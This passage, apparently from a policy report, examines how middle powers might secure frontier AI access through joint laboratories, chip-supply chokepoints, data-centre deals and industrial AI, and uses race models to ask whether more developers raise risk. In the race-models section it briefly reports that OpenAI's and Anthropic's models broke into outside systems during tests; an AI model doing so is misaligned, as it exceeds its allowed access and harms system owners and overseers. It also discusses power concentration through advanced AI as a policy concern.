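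The US government would have a reason to block chip sales to the coalition. Leicht thinks a government that restricts exports of frontier models is unlikely to ignore a project that uses American chips to build the same capabilities abroad. The sales would also be easy to block, since almost all the chips come through one American company, Nvidia. The coalition's main hope would be that Nvidia wanted the business and lobbied the government to allow it. As a last resort, members could threaten to withhold machines and materials that American chipmakers need.

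Jet engines offer a partial precedent. Airbus's first airliner used American engines, which the US government allowed even though Airbus was competing with Boeing. But in 1972 the government refused, on national security grounds, to let General Electric share the core of a military engine with the French company Snecma for a joint civilian engine. It relented in 1973, after Presidents Nixon and Pompidou discussed the issue, on conditions that protected the technology. The coalition might get a similar deal for chips, but the United States would have more reason to fear a rival frontier model than a rival passenger jet.

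Buying most of the chips early would reduce the risk, but only for a while. If world capacity keeps doubling every nine months, a coalition that could not buy more chips would have half its original share of that capacity after nine months and a quarter after 18.

The project would initially depend on American software too. AI agents already do much of the programming at leading laboratories, and a new developer would not have its own. According to Leicht, Anthropic restricts the use of its most advanced models for building competing ones. The project might have to start with open-weight agents, most of them Chinese, and accept slower progress until it could use its own.

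### Cooperation without a joint frontier model

Countries could also combine their strengths without creating one large laboratory. Brookings favours "modular sovereignty", in which countries develop different parts of the AI stack and make them work together. One might host data centres and another develop models or industrial software. This costs less than full independence and lets countries begin with what they already do well. But each country would depend on its partners, and the group would still lack a frontier model unless one of its members built one.

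Recent agreements mostly follow this approach. In February 2026, Canada and Germany launched a Sovereign Technology Alliance covering AI security, computing capacity and innovation (Government of Canada's *Canada and Germany sign AI joint declaration and launch Sovereign Technology Alliance* (2026)). In April, Canada and Finland agreed to explore Finnish participation (Government of Canada's *Canada-Finland Joint Statement on Sovereign Technology and AI Cooperation* (2026)). Canada and Germany are also jointly supporting Cohere, which has merged with Aleph Alpha, so the alliance is helping to build a transatlantic company as well as sharing research.

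Canada and the EU launched a broader Alliance for the Future in Montréal on 30 October 2026. Their *Joint Statement* (2026) promises cooperation on the technologies behind AI, from cloud services and computing infrastructure to data, models and software. According to the Prime Minister of Canada's *Canada and the European Union announce new Alliance for the Future* (2026), Canada has also joined the EU's supercomputing programme, which will give Canadian researchers and businesses access to Jupiter. The two sides will also negotiate Canadian participation in the EU's next research programme.

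Access to Jupiter is useful for a university or start-up, but its 24,000 chips are less than 1% of what Leicht thinks a frontier project needs. The alliance may matter more politically. It brings together two of the three members of Leicht's starting coalition, and Canada is working towards becoming the EU's first associate member. If the United States cut off its allies again, the two would already have some of the agreements and working relationships needed for a joint laboratory.

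Another possibility is a project led by the United States. Allies would contribute money, energy, data and researchers in return for guaranteed access to the resulting models. This would avoid the fight over chips and start from the world's best laboratories. Will MacAskill and Rose Hadshar of Forethought, a research group, have suggested Intelsat as a template. The United States and ten other countries set up that satellite consortium in 1964, with votes in proportion to investment. The American share began at 61%, and later rules capped each member at 40% of the votes.

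The United States accepted limits on its power over Intelsat partly because a global satellite network needed other countries as customers and as hosts for ground stations. It needs partners less in AI, where American companies can already raise the money and sell abroad. The F-35 fighter programme may be a better guide to what it would offer allies. Partners contributed money and got manufacturing work, but the United States stayed in control and expelled Turkey in 2019 for buying a Russian air-defence system. Allies in a joint AI project would need more than votes and a promise of access. They would be much safer if they had copies of the finished model in their own data centres and could keep running them without American permission.

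## Can control of chips, data centres and industrial data buy influence?

A joint laboratory would need American chips. Nvidia designs most of these chips, but it depends on suppliers in the Netherlands, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. Some of these suppliers hold a chokepoint, a step in the supply chain that few companies control and that others cannot quickly replace. Other countries have cheap electricity, space for data centres or decades of data from their factories. Their governments hope to trade these assets for reliable access to frontier models, and perhaps for a say in how developers build them.

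### How an AI chip is made

Nvidia designs its chips mostly with American software. Manufacturing starts with a polished silicon wafer, and two Japanese companies, Shin-Etsu and Sumco, make about half the world's supply. A factory coats the wafer with photoresist, a chemical that changes where light hits it. A lithography machine then projects the circuit pattern onto the coating. The finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only the Dutch company ASML sells machines that use it. A laser from the German company Trumpf produces the light by hitting droplets of molten tin 50,000 times a second, and mirrors from Zeiss, also German, focus the light.

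TSMC repeats this process for dozens of layers, which takes about three months. The finished processor then goes into a package with stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which supplies data fast enough to keep the processor busy.

| Step | Main suppliers | Rough share of the market | Time a replacement might take |
|---|---|---|---|
| EUV lithography machines | ASML (Netherlands) | 100% | A decade or more from scratch |
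| Mirrors for those machines | Zeiss (Germany) | 100% | About as long as the machine |
| Advanced photoresist | JSR, Tokyo Ohka Kogyo and others (Japan) | 90% | One to several years |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix and Samsung (South Korea) | 80% | Two to three years for a new factory |
| Fabrication of the most advanced chips | TSMC (Taiwan) | 90% | Three to five years for each factory |

The shares are rounded industry estimates from 2024 and 2025. The replacement times are rougher, but past projects give some idea. ASML delivered its first experimental EUV machines in 2006, but chipmakers did not use the technology in mass production until about 2019. By 2025, China had a prototype that generated EUV light but had not produced working chips. TSMC needed more than three years to build its first Arizona factory and start volume production, even with its own engineers and designs. South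 Korea has less leverage over the United States than its market share suggests, because the American company Micron makes most of the remaining HBM.

Governments often overlook positions in the AI supply chain that could give them influence. Liu and Turobov divide the chain into 14 layers and 137 elements, and compare these with 117 policy and regulatory documents. The documents tend to mention familiar elements, such as language models and capital investment, and omit materials, packaging and networking hardware.

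### When is a threat believable?

If ASML stopped deliveries, TSMC could keep making chips on the machines it already has. It would struggle to expand, and the existing machines would eventually fail without ASML's parts and engineers. An embargo would therefore take months or years to have its full effect. Most EUV machines are in Taiwan and South Korea, so a Dutch embargo meant to influence Washington would first hurt two likely partners.

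Even if the other side is certain to give in, carrying out a threat pays only if

G > S + R

where G is what the concession is worth, S the sales that the country's own companies lose and R the cost of retaliation. ASML sold €8.3 billion of EUV machines in 2024. Suppose that stopping those sales for a year would win Europe guaranteed access to frontier models worth €10 billion. That leaves €1.7 billion to cover every form of American retaliation, including tariffs, limits on chip sales and reduced military support. The benefit would also go to the whole of Europe while a Dutch company lost the sales, so other countries would have to compensate the Netherlands.

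So far the United States has made more use of ASML's monopoly than the Netherlands has. The Dutch government licensed the sale of an EUV machine to China in 2018, then let the licence lapse the next year after American lobbying. In September 2023 it began requiring licences for ASML's more advanced deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines, an older technology that can still make fairly advanced chips. A month later the United States claimed authority over some older DUV models if they contained any American parts and were going to certain Chinese factories. In 2024 the Netherlands regained formal control over licensing those models, largely by adopting the American restriction.

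The Dutch government gave its own security reasons for these controls, and may well have wanted some of them anyway. But there is no public sign that it got a concession on AI in return. It also accepted a commercial risk, since China provided more than a third of ASML's sales in 2024. The newsletter writer guywj argues in *The Future's Not Set* that having ASML has increased American pressure on Europe, because Washington can escalate in security, finance and trade, where Europe is weaker.

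Under its foreign direct product rules, the United States can also control goods that foreign companies make abroad with American technology, which Brookings notes includes some chipmaking equipment. In December 2024 it used such a rule to restrict sales of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) to China, including sales by Samsung and SK Hynix, so South Korea could not decide alone who bought the memory its companies made.

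Using a chokepoint also gives customers a reason to stop depending on it. In 2019, during a dispute over wartime forced labour, Japan tightened controls on exports of three chipmaking materials to South Korea. Korean companies found other suppliers and expanded production at home. By 2022, South Korea's imports of Japanese hydrogen fluoride, one of the three, had fallen by more than four-fifths. Photoresist, another of the three, was harder to replace, and South Korea still bought most of it from Japan.

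### Retaliation against American chip controls

China has shown that control of a key supply can change US policy. In 2023 it responded to American, Dutch and Japanese chip controls by requiring export licences for gallium and germanium, two metals used in electronics. In October 2025 it announced much broader controls on rare earths, about 90% of which it refines. Within weeks the United States agreed to a one-year suspension of a new rule that extended its export restrictions to subsidiaries of blacklisted companies, and China suspended its new controls.

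The countries in the table have not publicly retaliated in this way. Unlike China, they rely on the United States for defence as well as technology. Their companies also earn a great deal from the American AI boom and would lose some of that income in a dispute.

In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that gave 18 countries and territories almost unlimited access to AI chips and capped sales to most others. The favoured group included the Netherlands, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, which all control critical parts of the chip supply chain. But it also included Ireland and New Zealand, which control nothing comparable, so being a trusted partner probably mattered more. The cap applied to several EU countries, including Poland, and the European Commission objected but took no countermeasures. After heavy lobbying by Nvidia and others, the Trump administration withdrew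 the rule in May 2025, before companies had to comply.

If countries pooled their assets, their threats would be harder to deflect. guywj describes an outline by the investor Judith Dada that combines Dutch lithography, Korean memory, Japanese equipment, German industrial data, and Canadian and Norwegian energy. Members could agree to treat pressure on one as pressure on all. They would have to share the losses, and Japan and South Korea would risk losing American protection against China and North Korea.

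Other writers think these countries should offer help rather than threaten to withhold it. Forethought suggests that middle powers take advantage of the United States' need for their help to beat China. Leicht, in *Forging a Pax Silica*, sees mutual dependency as a sounder basis for an alliance than shared values, as long as the allies keep producing something the United States wants. Brookings sees mutual dependence as a reason for restraint and warns against using chokepoints to apply pressure at all, because this would invite the confrontation that these countries want to avoid.

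Brookings is probably right about public threats. But dependence restrains Washington only if officials there take it into account, and they seem to have given little thought to allies before the June 2026 order. A supplier government could at least tell American officials which deliveries a sudden cut-off would put at risk.

### Trading data centres for access to models

Countries without a chokepoint can offer sites for data centres to run models. Developers need a lot of computing power to serve their users, but local opposition and slow grid connections limit how fast they can build data centres in the United States. In a June 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation, Leicht used the term "compute-for-access" for a bargain in which a country provides a site, power and quick permits, and the developer promises it access to the same models as American customers, at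 the same time.

A host country's main attraction is speed. Leicht thinks a country that could build a gigawatt of data centres in one to two years would have a good chance of such a deal. A gigawatt running all year uses 8.8 terawatt-hours, or about 6% of Norway's annual electricity consumption, which is a large commitment even for a country with plentiful power. Data centres may also attract adversaries who want to harm a rival, according to Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas*. The host could therefore take on some of America's security risks.

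The main deals so far promise less than Leicht's bargain.

| Host | What it offered | What it was to get | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Arab Emirates | A 5-gigawatt campus, and funding for American data centres at least as large | Advanced Nvidia chips | The United States approved the first large sales to an Emirati company in November 2025 |
| Norway | Hydropower and a site for a planned 100,000 chips | Priority computing time for Norwegian start-ups and researchers | OpenAI partly withdrew, and Microsoft took over |
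| Britain | Sites within a wider technology partnership | Investment and cooperation | The United States paused the partnership, and OpenAI backed out of its part |

According to Leicht, none of these deals guarantees access to new frontier models. The Emirates were in a poor position to ask for this, because persuading Washington to allow the chip sales was already difficult. The Norwegian deal covered computing time, which is useful only to people who already have a model to run. OpenAI blamed energy prices and copyright law for pulling back in Britain, where the wider partnership had already stalled over unrelated trade demands.

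Leicht concludes that countries should make agreements with developers rather than with the American government. A developer with billions of dollars in computing capacity abroad would have a reason to lobby Washington against restrictions that put those sites at risk. This advice seems sensible, since Nvidia's lobbying against the chip caps probably helped the capped countries more than their own protests did.

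The interviewer, Tom Reed, objected that developers would be powerless if Washington ordered them to stop. Leicht replied that the cut-off of Fable 5 was irrelevant because Americans lost the model too, so it would not have broken a promise of equal access. But Americans lost it only because Anthropic could not check users' nationality. A company with better identity checks could have kept serving Americans alone, which an equal-access clause is supposed to prevent.

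Such a clause would be hard to enforce even then. Contracts commonly excuse a company when a government order prevents it from performing. Leicht also notes that an exporter can always claim a shortage, as oil producers do, and that nobody can stockpile AI capability in advance. *The Moonshot*, which Leicht wrote the same month as the interview, is much more pessimistic: "no interdependence and rational economic incentive truly binds this sort of administration".

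A host would be safer with a remedy it could apply itself. The agreement could let it take over some of the site's chips if access stopped and use them for an open-weight model. The US government might object when it licensed the chips, so the host would have to negotiate this right before construction began.

Leicht thinks hosting data centres would not be enough to secure access to the most sensitive models, such as those in Project Glasswing. Foreign companies and agencies would also have to meet security standards, probably American ones, including limits on their ties to China. Wired reported that officials issued the June order partly because SK Telecom, a Korean company they alleged had Chinese connections, had access to Mythos. A country that wants such access may therefore have to give up some freedom to deal with both powers.

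### Should European industry join forces with American laboratories?

Leicht's essay *Alliance Engine* extends the bargain from data centres to factories. Leicht once mocked industrial AI as a slogan of uninspiring national strategies, but now thinks it could work if European manufacturers use American frontier models. The manufacturers have process data and engineers who understand it, while American developers have the models but few factories.

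Developers need such partners to turn their models' ideas into products. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Leicht gave the example of a cure for cancer, which somebody would still have to test and manufacture. Robots and weapons raise the same problem. *Alliance Engine* therefore recommends that governments encourage joint ventures through subsidies and looser rules on industrial data. Each side would then depend on the other, so neither could easily take all the profit.

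The competition economist Cristina Caffarra thinks this would leave Europe worse off. In *“Middle Power Leverage” is Vassalage with Better Branding*, Caffarra (2026) asks who will control the combined system and collect the profits once a factory depends on an American model. American companies already dominate cloud computing in Europe, and she expects them to do the same in industry, producing "more dependency, moved down a level from the cloud into the factory". She also rejects the term "middle power", which she thinks makes Europe a supplicant, and wants Europe to build its own stack.

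The disagreement is about what happens after the contract is signed. In a simple model of bargaining, two partners split equally whatever they earn beyond what each could earn alone. The manufacturer gets

a + (V − a − b) / 2

where V is the venture's yearly profit, a what the manufacturer could earn without the developer and b what the developer could earn without the manufacturer. Suppose that V is €100 million, a is €40 million and b is €20 million. The manufacturer gets €60 million. After five years, the developer has learned enough from the data to sell a similar system to the manufacturer's competitors, so b rises to €50 million. The manufacturer has rebuilt its factory around one model, and a falls to €20 million. If they renegotiate, the manufacturer gets only €35 million, although the venture is as profitable as before.

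Caffarra is right that a fair first contract does not prevent this. But a manufacturer could protect itself by keeping the data on its own computers, forbidding the developer from using what it learns to help competitors, and regularly testing a second model so that it can switch. Large companies such as Siemens could probably insist on such terms, while a small toolmaker would need a trade association or a regulator to do so on its behalf.

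Caffarra's alternative has a similar weakness, because a European stack would still run on Nvidia chips for years and its models would probably be worse at first. Leicht thinks small, specialised models do poorly on cost and quality, though Caffarra complains that the evidence comes from the frontier laboratories. Manufacturers could settle much of this disagreement by comparing a frontier model with a cheaper European one on the same production line. If the European model is nearly as good, they have little reason to depend on the frontier model.

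### Europe 2031

Europe 2031's *Summary* (2026) describes what might happen if Europe pursued sovereignty but neglected leverage. Its eight authors include Dada and Daan Juijn, who worked on CFG's design for a European laboratory. In its scenario, Germany and France propose in 2027 that critical public services use only European AI. When a wave of ransomware follows, the organisations that have already switched suffer most because their defences rely on weaker models.

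In one scenario, Washington makes the Dutch stop exporting ASML's older machines to China in 2028, and Europe negotiates nothing in return. A year later the United States rations frontier AI by country, halving what most of Europe gets from American cloud companies. The EU considers using its "trade bazooka", a 2023 law that lets it restrict trade with a country that coerces it, but too few governments vote in favour. In 2031 the White House demands control of ASML itself. Europe has to choose between becoming an American protectorate, siding with China and declining in isolation.

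The Dutch episode is the most plausible part, since it closely follows what happened between 2019 and 2024. The ransomware story assumes that European organisations could not use an American model for defence while keeping a European one for other work, but a sensible law would let them use both. The later events depend on one another and on very fast progress in AI, so the full sequence is much less likely than any single step.

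The scenario's recommendations include building tens of gigawatts of data centres in Europe, partly through American companies, on terms that keep the data centres under European jurisdiction and guarantee access to models. They also include forming a small coalition with countries such as Norway, Britain, Japan and South Korea, and screening foreign takeovers of manufacturers more closely.

Critics of *Europe 2031* mostly object to the first of these. In The Parliament Magazine's *Europe's doomsday AI scenario comes alive*, Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute says that Europe should not copy the American model of huge data centres and autonomous models, because of the safety consequences. Frederike Kaltheuner's *Europe 2031 is a bet not a forecast* argues that the story shows the danger of ignoring a real threat but leaves out the danger of committing to a false one. If frontier models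 turned out to matter less than expected, Europe would have given up land, power and regulatory freedom for something it could have bought cheaply. According to Science|Business' *Europe 2031 scenario offers stark message about consequences of European inaction*, the scenario deliberately omits AI's other risks, on the view that Europe must preserve its agency before it can do anything else.

### Industrial AI in regulated sectors

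Brookings suggests concentrating on markets where buyers care who controls a system and which country's law applies to it, such as hospitals, power grids, water systems, railways, ports and defence maintenance. China has about two million industrial robots in operation, roughly 4.5 times as many as Japan, so competing on price would probably fail. But a security service may refuse a Chinese controller in a power grid at any price. American companies are also less established in these markets than in office software.

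In *Can Europe's industrial legacy give it an AI advantage?*, Forsdick (2026) describes Siemens as betting heavily on industrial AI, and manufacturers' data as a possible advantage for Europe. But this data gives a country little influence if every factory stores it differently or refuses to share it.

Brookings proposes that governments create demand for industrial AI by committing to buy it. EU public authorities spend about €2 trillion a year on goods, services and works. One percent of that would be €20 billion a year, twice the public money on offer for the AI gigafactories over the whole programme. Companies could borrow against the orders, as Airbus did with its first aircraft, and would collect operating data once their systems were in use. Japan and Korea would open their tenders to European suppliers in return for access to European tenders.

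One drawback is that world trade rules limit discrimination against foreign suppliers, though they make exceptions for security. Public bodies would also sometimes pay more for a worse product. Brookings itself estimates that the whole effort would probably cost several hundred billion dollars over several years, so it may not be cheaper than Leicht's frontier project. But governments could begin with one hospital network or railway and stop if the results were poor, whereas a half-finished frontier laboratory would be of little use.

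Industrial AI would not replace access to frontier models. The Brookings plan allows countries to build on American or Chinese open-weight models where that is safe and cheap, so it mainly gives them control over how they use AI in important services. It might also give them bargaining power later, if American developers came to need their markets and the data from them.

### Has leverage changed how developers build models?

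Supply-chain leverage has mostly affected who can buy chips and use models. When it has affected how models are built, the results have not always been what the country applying it wanted. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on Nvidia H800 chips, which had slower connections than the standard version to comply with the American export rules of the time. Its engineers wrote code to work around the slower connections. The American controls, which rely on Taiwanese factories and Dutch machines, thus gave a Chinese developer a reason to become more efficient.

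Legal pressure has had a more deliberate effect on training data. In 2024 Ireland's data protection regulator took X to court for training its Grok models on Europeans' public posts, and X agreed to stop using posts it had collected over about three months. The regulator's power came from European privacy law and X's presence in Ireland, not from the chip supply chain. No country is publicly known to have used a chip chokepoint or a data-centre deal to make a frontier developer change how it trains a model.

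Part of the reason is that a supplier can be several contracts removed from the AI developer. ASML sells to TSMC, which makes chips for Nvidia, which supplies the cloud companies that serve developers. A Dutch condition about safety testing would have to pass through all of these contracts, and each company would have a reason to resist it. A country that hosts a data centre deals with the developer more directly. Most hosting deals, though, are for running finished models, so the host could interrupt the service but not influence the next training run.

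Industrial customers are better placed to ask for changes. A railway can refuse a system unless it records its decisions and hands control back to a person when its confidence is low. The developer could often meet such demands in the software around the model, but if enough large customers wanted the same thing, training the model to do it would be cheaper.

Europe 2031 suggests that a coalition could use its combined leverage to demand safer and more reliable models as well as access to them. It could realistically start by demanding that its members' AI security institutes be allowed to test new models before release. This would be a small burden on developers, and each government could easily tell whether it had received what it was promised. The coalition could write the condition into its data-centre agreements, but the US government would still have to let developers comply.

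## Would more frontier developers make AI safer or more dangerous?

A coalition that built its own frontier model, rather than only using its leverage to get new models tested, would add a competitor, and the existing developers might respond by taking less care. In most formal models of such races, extra competitors increase the danger. The size of the increase depends on how close the newcomer gets to the leader and how badly each side wants to avoid losing to the other.

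### A race in which safety costs speed

The best-known model comes from Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*. Several teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, which it cannot change, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is

c − s

and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is its enmity towards rivals. A team with no enmity does not care who wins. If e is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

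Suppose that all the teams know one another's capabilities and that the leader is ahead of the second team by D. If the leader chooses safety s, the second team can win only by cutting its own safety to just below s − D. Winning that way is worth about s − D to the second team, while letting the leader win is worth s × (1 − e). The second team therefore has no reason to cut corners as long as

s ≤ D / e

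The leader wants to be as safe as it can while still winning, so it sets its safety at D/e, up to a maximum of 1. The table shows the results when enmity is 0.5 and the leader starts with a lead of 0.3.

| Who enters | Gap between the top two | Winner's safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0.3 | 0.6 | 40% |
| A team 0.1 behind the leader | 0.1 | 0.2 | 80% |
| A team 0.5 behind the leader | 0.3 | 0.6 | 40% |
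| A team 0.4 ahead of the old leader | 0.4 | 0.8 | 20% |

Extra teams make disaster more likely on average, because the more teams there are, the closer together the top two are likely to be. If the teams' capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and enmity is 1, the average chance of disaster is 67% with two teams and 83% with five. A new team doesn't affect the risk if it stays behind the existing second team, and it lowers the risk if it pulls well ahead of all the others.

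The one exception is that adding teams reduces the risk when teams know only their own capability and capability matters much more to winning than cutting corners on safety. Only weak teams cut corners in that case, and a weak team is less likely to win against many rivals. With enmity of 0.5 and capabilities spread between 0 and 5, the paper's formula gives a 3% chance of disaster for two teams and 1.3% for five.

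The model relies on strong assumptions. Each unit of safety reduces a team's speed by the same amount, the team with the highest score always wins, and only the winner can cause a disaster. The teams also choose once and never learn from one another. Real developers often copy each other, and some safety work also makes an AI system more useful.

Even so, under this model, the national programmes under way seem to have little effect on how careful the leading developers are. Mistral's best AI system, for example, is well behind those of several American and Chinese developers. The model predicts that a project would make the leading developers less careful only if it came close to matching them, which would cost perhaps $500 billion.

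### What later models add

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, drop the assumption that the highest score always wins. In their model, a lead improves a state's odds by an amount that depends on how decisive the race is. With a lead of 0.1, a state wins about 55% of the time if decisiveness is 2 and 99% of the time if it is 50. When a small lead barely changes the odds, states gain little by cutting corners, so they take more care. Frontier AI resembles this safer case only while rivals can catch up quickly.

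The paper also considers races in which the eventual loser can cause a disaster, because it runs its own tests. This makes both sides less careful, since each bears the full burden of its own precautions but gets only part of the benefit. When neither state knows its own capability, enmity is 0.9 and both contribute equally to the risk, each chooses 55% as much safety as when only the winner can cause a disaster. AI looks more like a race in which the loser can cause one too. OpenAI's and Anthropic's models broke into outside systems during tests, and a developer in fifth place could also have let that happen.

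Stafford, Trager and Dafoe's *Safety Not Guaranteed* examines when a country that is behind will use a risky technology. If it is far behind, or only moderately hostile to the leader, it waits until it has caught up. The danger comes from a capable and very hostile country that is close enough to win by neglecting safety. A Canadian or European project would probably be much less hostile to American developers than a Chinese one. Hostility also matters a great deal in the Armstrong model, which gives every team the same enmity, but the same reasoning works if enmity differs. In the example above, an entrant 0.1 behind the leader would leave the leader's safety at 0.6 if the entrant's enmity were about 0.17 or less.

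People may behave less calmly than the equations predict. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), people chose between safe and unsafe development over at least five rounds, with a one-in-five chance that the game would end after each further round. Falling behind made players more likely to choose unsafe development. A game is weak evidence about governments, but any new national laboratory would start behind, with politicians who had promised voters that it would catch up.

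Most models of races between states have only two players, so they cannot show directly what a third would do. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) concedes that the real race may include private companies and smaller states. Models of competing companies deal with numbers more directly. In Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, each company divides its computing power between research, safety and customers. It accepts another month of delay only if the month would reduce the industry's total hazard by at least

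N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π

Here N is the number of companies, r the monthly rate at which they discount future profits, κ how much a month's head start improves a company's odds of leading the market, and π the leader's share of the industry's value. The first part grows with N because each company considers only its own share of the danger. The second part grows with N because each company has more rivals to take market leadership from, even though π shrinks somewhat.

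In Gan's main example, this threshold is 5% a month for two companies, 8.3% for three and 10.6% for four. The chance of catastrophe rises from 53% with two companies to 75% with three and 81% with four. Gan takes the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and fits the model to it, so these figures are not forecasts. The rise from two companies to three is more informative than the percentages themselves. But that rise assumes that each new company has as much computing power as the existing ones, and no middle-power developer has that much.

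*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) instead assumes that companies share a fixed pool of resources, and still finds that dividing it among more companies shifts effort from safety to speed. Above a certain number of companies, they keep racing even though they expect to be worse off if they succeed. The assumption of a fixed pool fits the supply of AI chips fairly well in the short run, since chips sold to a European laboratory would otherwise have gone to someone else. However, the paper also finds that a cautious public developer can improve the outcome in some circumstances, so the effect of new developers depends on who they are as well as how many there are.

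Some models of competition give less reason to worry about additional developers. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, find that a race to the bottom is more likely when companies use similar technology, which suggests that an entrant with a different approach would do less harm. They also find that companies sometimes wait too long to deploy AI because they would rather let a rival discover the problems first. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026), which models developers selling to other businesses, suggests that its conclusions would be much the same with any number of developers. But this may not apply to the disasters in the race models, which would hurt everybody, because customers mainly care about failures that would hurt them.

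### What happened when real competitors arrived

The clearest case is Google's response to OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in November 2022. Google already had powerful language models but had been slow to release them. After ChatGPT's success, Google said it would "recalibrate" the level of risk it was willing to accept, according to *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* (Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager, 2024). This fits the race models well, since a rival had suddenly caught up with a cautious leader.

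DeepSeek's effect is harder to establish. The company released its R1 reasoning model on 20 January 2025, and a week later Nvidia lost almost $600 billion of market value in a day. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the new competition invigorating and promised to "pull up some releases". OpenAI launched its o3-mini model on 31 January, but Altman had said on 17 January, before R1 came out, that it would arrive in about two weeks. OpenAI and its partners announced Stargate, their data-centre project, the day after R1's release, too soon for it to be a response. In China, Alibaba released a new model on the first day of the Lunar New Year holiday, an unusual date that suggests it was in a hurry.

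DeepSeek therefore probably moved some launches forward by days or weeks, but there is little sign that it made the leading American developers reach new capabilities sooner. It may have helped trailing developers more, because it published R1's weights and explained how it had trained the model to reason. The episode also shows a weakness in the Armstrong model, in which a team that is not close to winning has no effect on the leader. DeepSeek was still behind OpenAI, but it charged much less, and companies respond to rivals that threaten their prices and their standing with investors.

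There is better evidence that competition in general puts pressure on safety work. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time for some safety tests from months to days, and that people familiar with the testing blamed competitive pressure. The same month, OpenAI revised its safety framework to say that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Under a rule like that, a new frontier developer that was less careful than the existing ones could lead them to lower their standards, even if it never took the lead.

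Competition can also reward safety. The Civitas Institute, an American think tank, argues that a competitive market can produce well-behaved AI if customers understand the risks of each product, and says California's disclosure law should help them do so. This is plausible for faults that customers notice, such as a coding agent deleting files, but less so for a model that helps someone make a weapon, because most of the victims would not be customers.

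### More places to steal from

Anyone who steals a frontier model's weights can run the model without its safeguards. Belfield (2024) reported in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that no AI company met the third of five security levels defined by the research organisation RAND. A company at that level could probably stop criminal groups and its own employees from stealing a model, but not a capable state. Security has presumably improved since 2024, but insiders remain a threat. In January 2026 an American jury convicted a former Google engineer of stealing trade secrets about the company's AI computing systems.

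Suppose each frontier developer has a 5% chance a year of having its best model stolen, and that the thefts are independent. The chance of at least one theft is 23% a year with five developers and 26% with six. The increase would be larger if the sixth developer had weaker security than the others. A multinational project could well have weaker security, since it would hire quickly from many countries and have to share information with several governments. It would also be a tempting target for the United States and China, which have the best hackers.

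But a stolen model adds to the danger only if it is better than what the thief can already download. Most models from middle powers are still weaker than the best Chinese open-weight models. Deliberately releasing a mediocre model also gives attackers nothing new. If a country released a frontier model, however, defenders would lose the months they now have to fix software before attackers get equally good tools.

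Publication does have one advantage in Gan's model. If every developer published its discoveries immediately, none could get ahead, and all would slow to the pace they would have chosen together. Gan acknowledges that real releases fall well short of this, because they come late, leave out private research and reach foreign rivals. A single European laboratory that published everything would help its competitors without creating these conditions.

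Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager are pessimistic about containing AI once it has spread, because data and software are easy to copy. Among multilateral approaches to powerful military technologies, they find strong historical precedent only for combining limits on a technology's spread with norms for its use. Every country that builds its own frontier model makes this approach harder and gives its neighbours a reason to want one too.

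Another worry is that a new laboratory would use up scarce safety researchers. In 2025 Stephen McAleese, who tracks the size of the field, estimated that about 600 people worldwide worked full-time on technical AI safety. CFG's design for a European laboratory called for 3,000 staff. If a tenth of them worked on safety, the laboratory would need 300 safety researchers, half as many as McAleese counted. It would train many of them itself, and those it hired from elsewhere would still do safety work. But the researchers it hired would leave the companies whose models are the most dangerous, and they would spend time on ordinary problems of a model that was catching up, which other developers had already solved.

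### Would another developer limit the leaders' power?

The strongest argument for more frontier developers is that having very few may also be dangerous. The Astralis Foundation warns that a company, state or small group that controls much more advanced AI could gain economic, political and military power that no one else could check. Longview Philanthropy's *Request for proposals on extreme power concentration* adds that such power might be unusually hard to reverse. Authoritarian governments have often fallen when a leader died, citizens rebelled or a foreign power intervened, but a regime with advanced AI might survive all three.

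Race models mostly leave out the danger that the winner will use AI to dominate everyone else. In the Armstrong model, only an accident counts as a disaster, so a winner that builds safe AI and then dominates the others counts as a success. The other teams' loss appears only in their enmity, which the model treats as a cause of risk. But a country may have good reasons not to want a rival to win, and it would be odd to call those reasons mere hostility.

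The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949 and did not use that position to take over the world, but Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager caution against counting on the first developer of transformative AI to show the same restraint. They also note that many thinkers of the early nuclear era wanted an international monopoly on nuclear technology. A monopoly would need less intrusive monitoring than a world of many developers, but countries would have to give up some sovereignty to whoever ran it.

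More American companies would add little protection against the American government, which restricted both Anthropic's and OpenAI's models in June 2026. A frontier developer in Europe or Canada would be outside the American government's direct control, so this protection depends more on how many independent governments have frontier developers than on how many companies there are. However, the new developer's own government might abuse it to spy on citizens or weaken the opposition.

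To be an effective check on the leader, another developer would need AI that is nearly as capable, because a much weaker AI could not defend its owner against a stronger one. But in the Armstrong model, a close race is the most dangerous kind. Countries could reduce this tension in two ways. Those with little enmity between them could build AI close to the frontier, since they would have less reason to cut corners to beat each other. Countries could also share control of one developer instead of creating another.

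Belfield prefers the second and proposes a project run by the United States, its allies and leading companies. Belfield ranks it above both private companies and a purely American project on legitimacy, safety, avoiding adversarial races, peacefulness and resistance to misuse, but second on security and last on feasibility. The rankings are Belfield's own judgements from 2024, before American restrictions on models made allies more suspicious. They also depend on the project eventually absorbing the private ones. Otherwise, it would be another competitor.

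### Could a new developer be safer than the existing ones?

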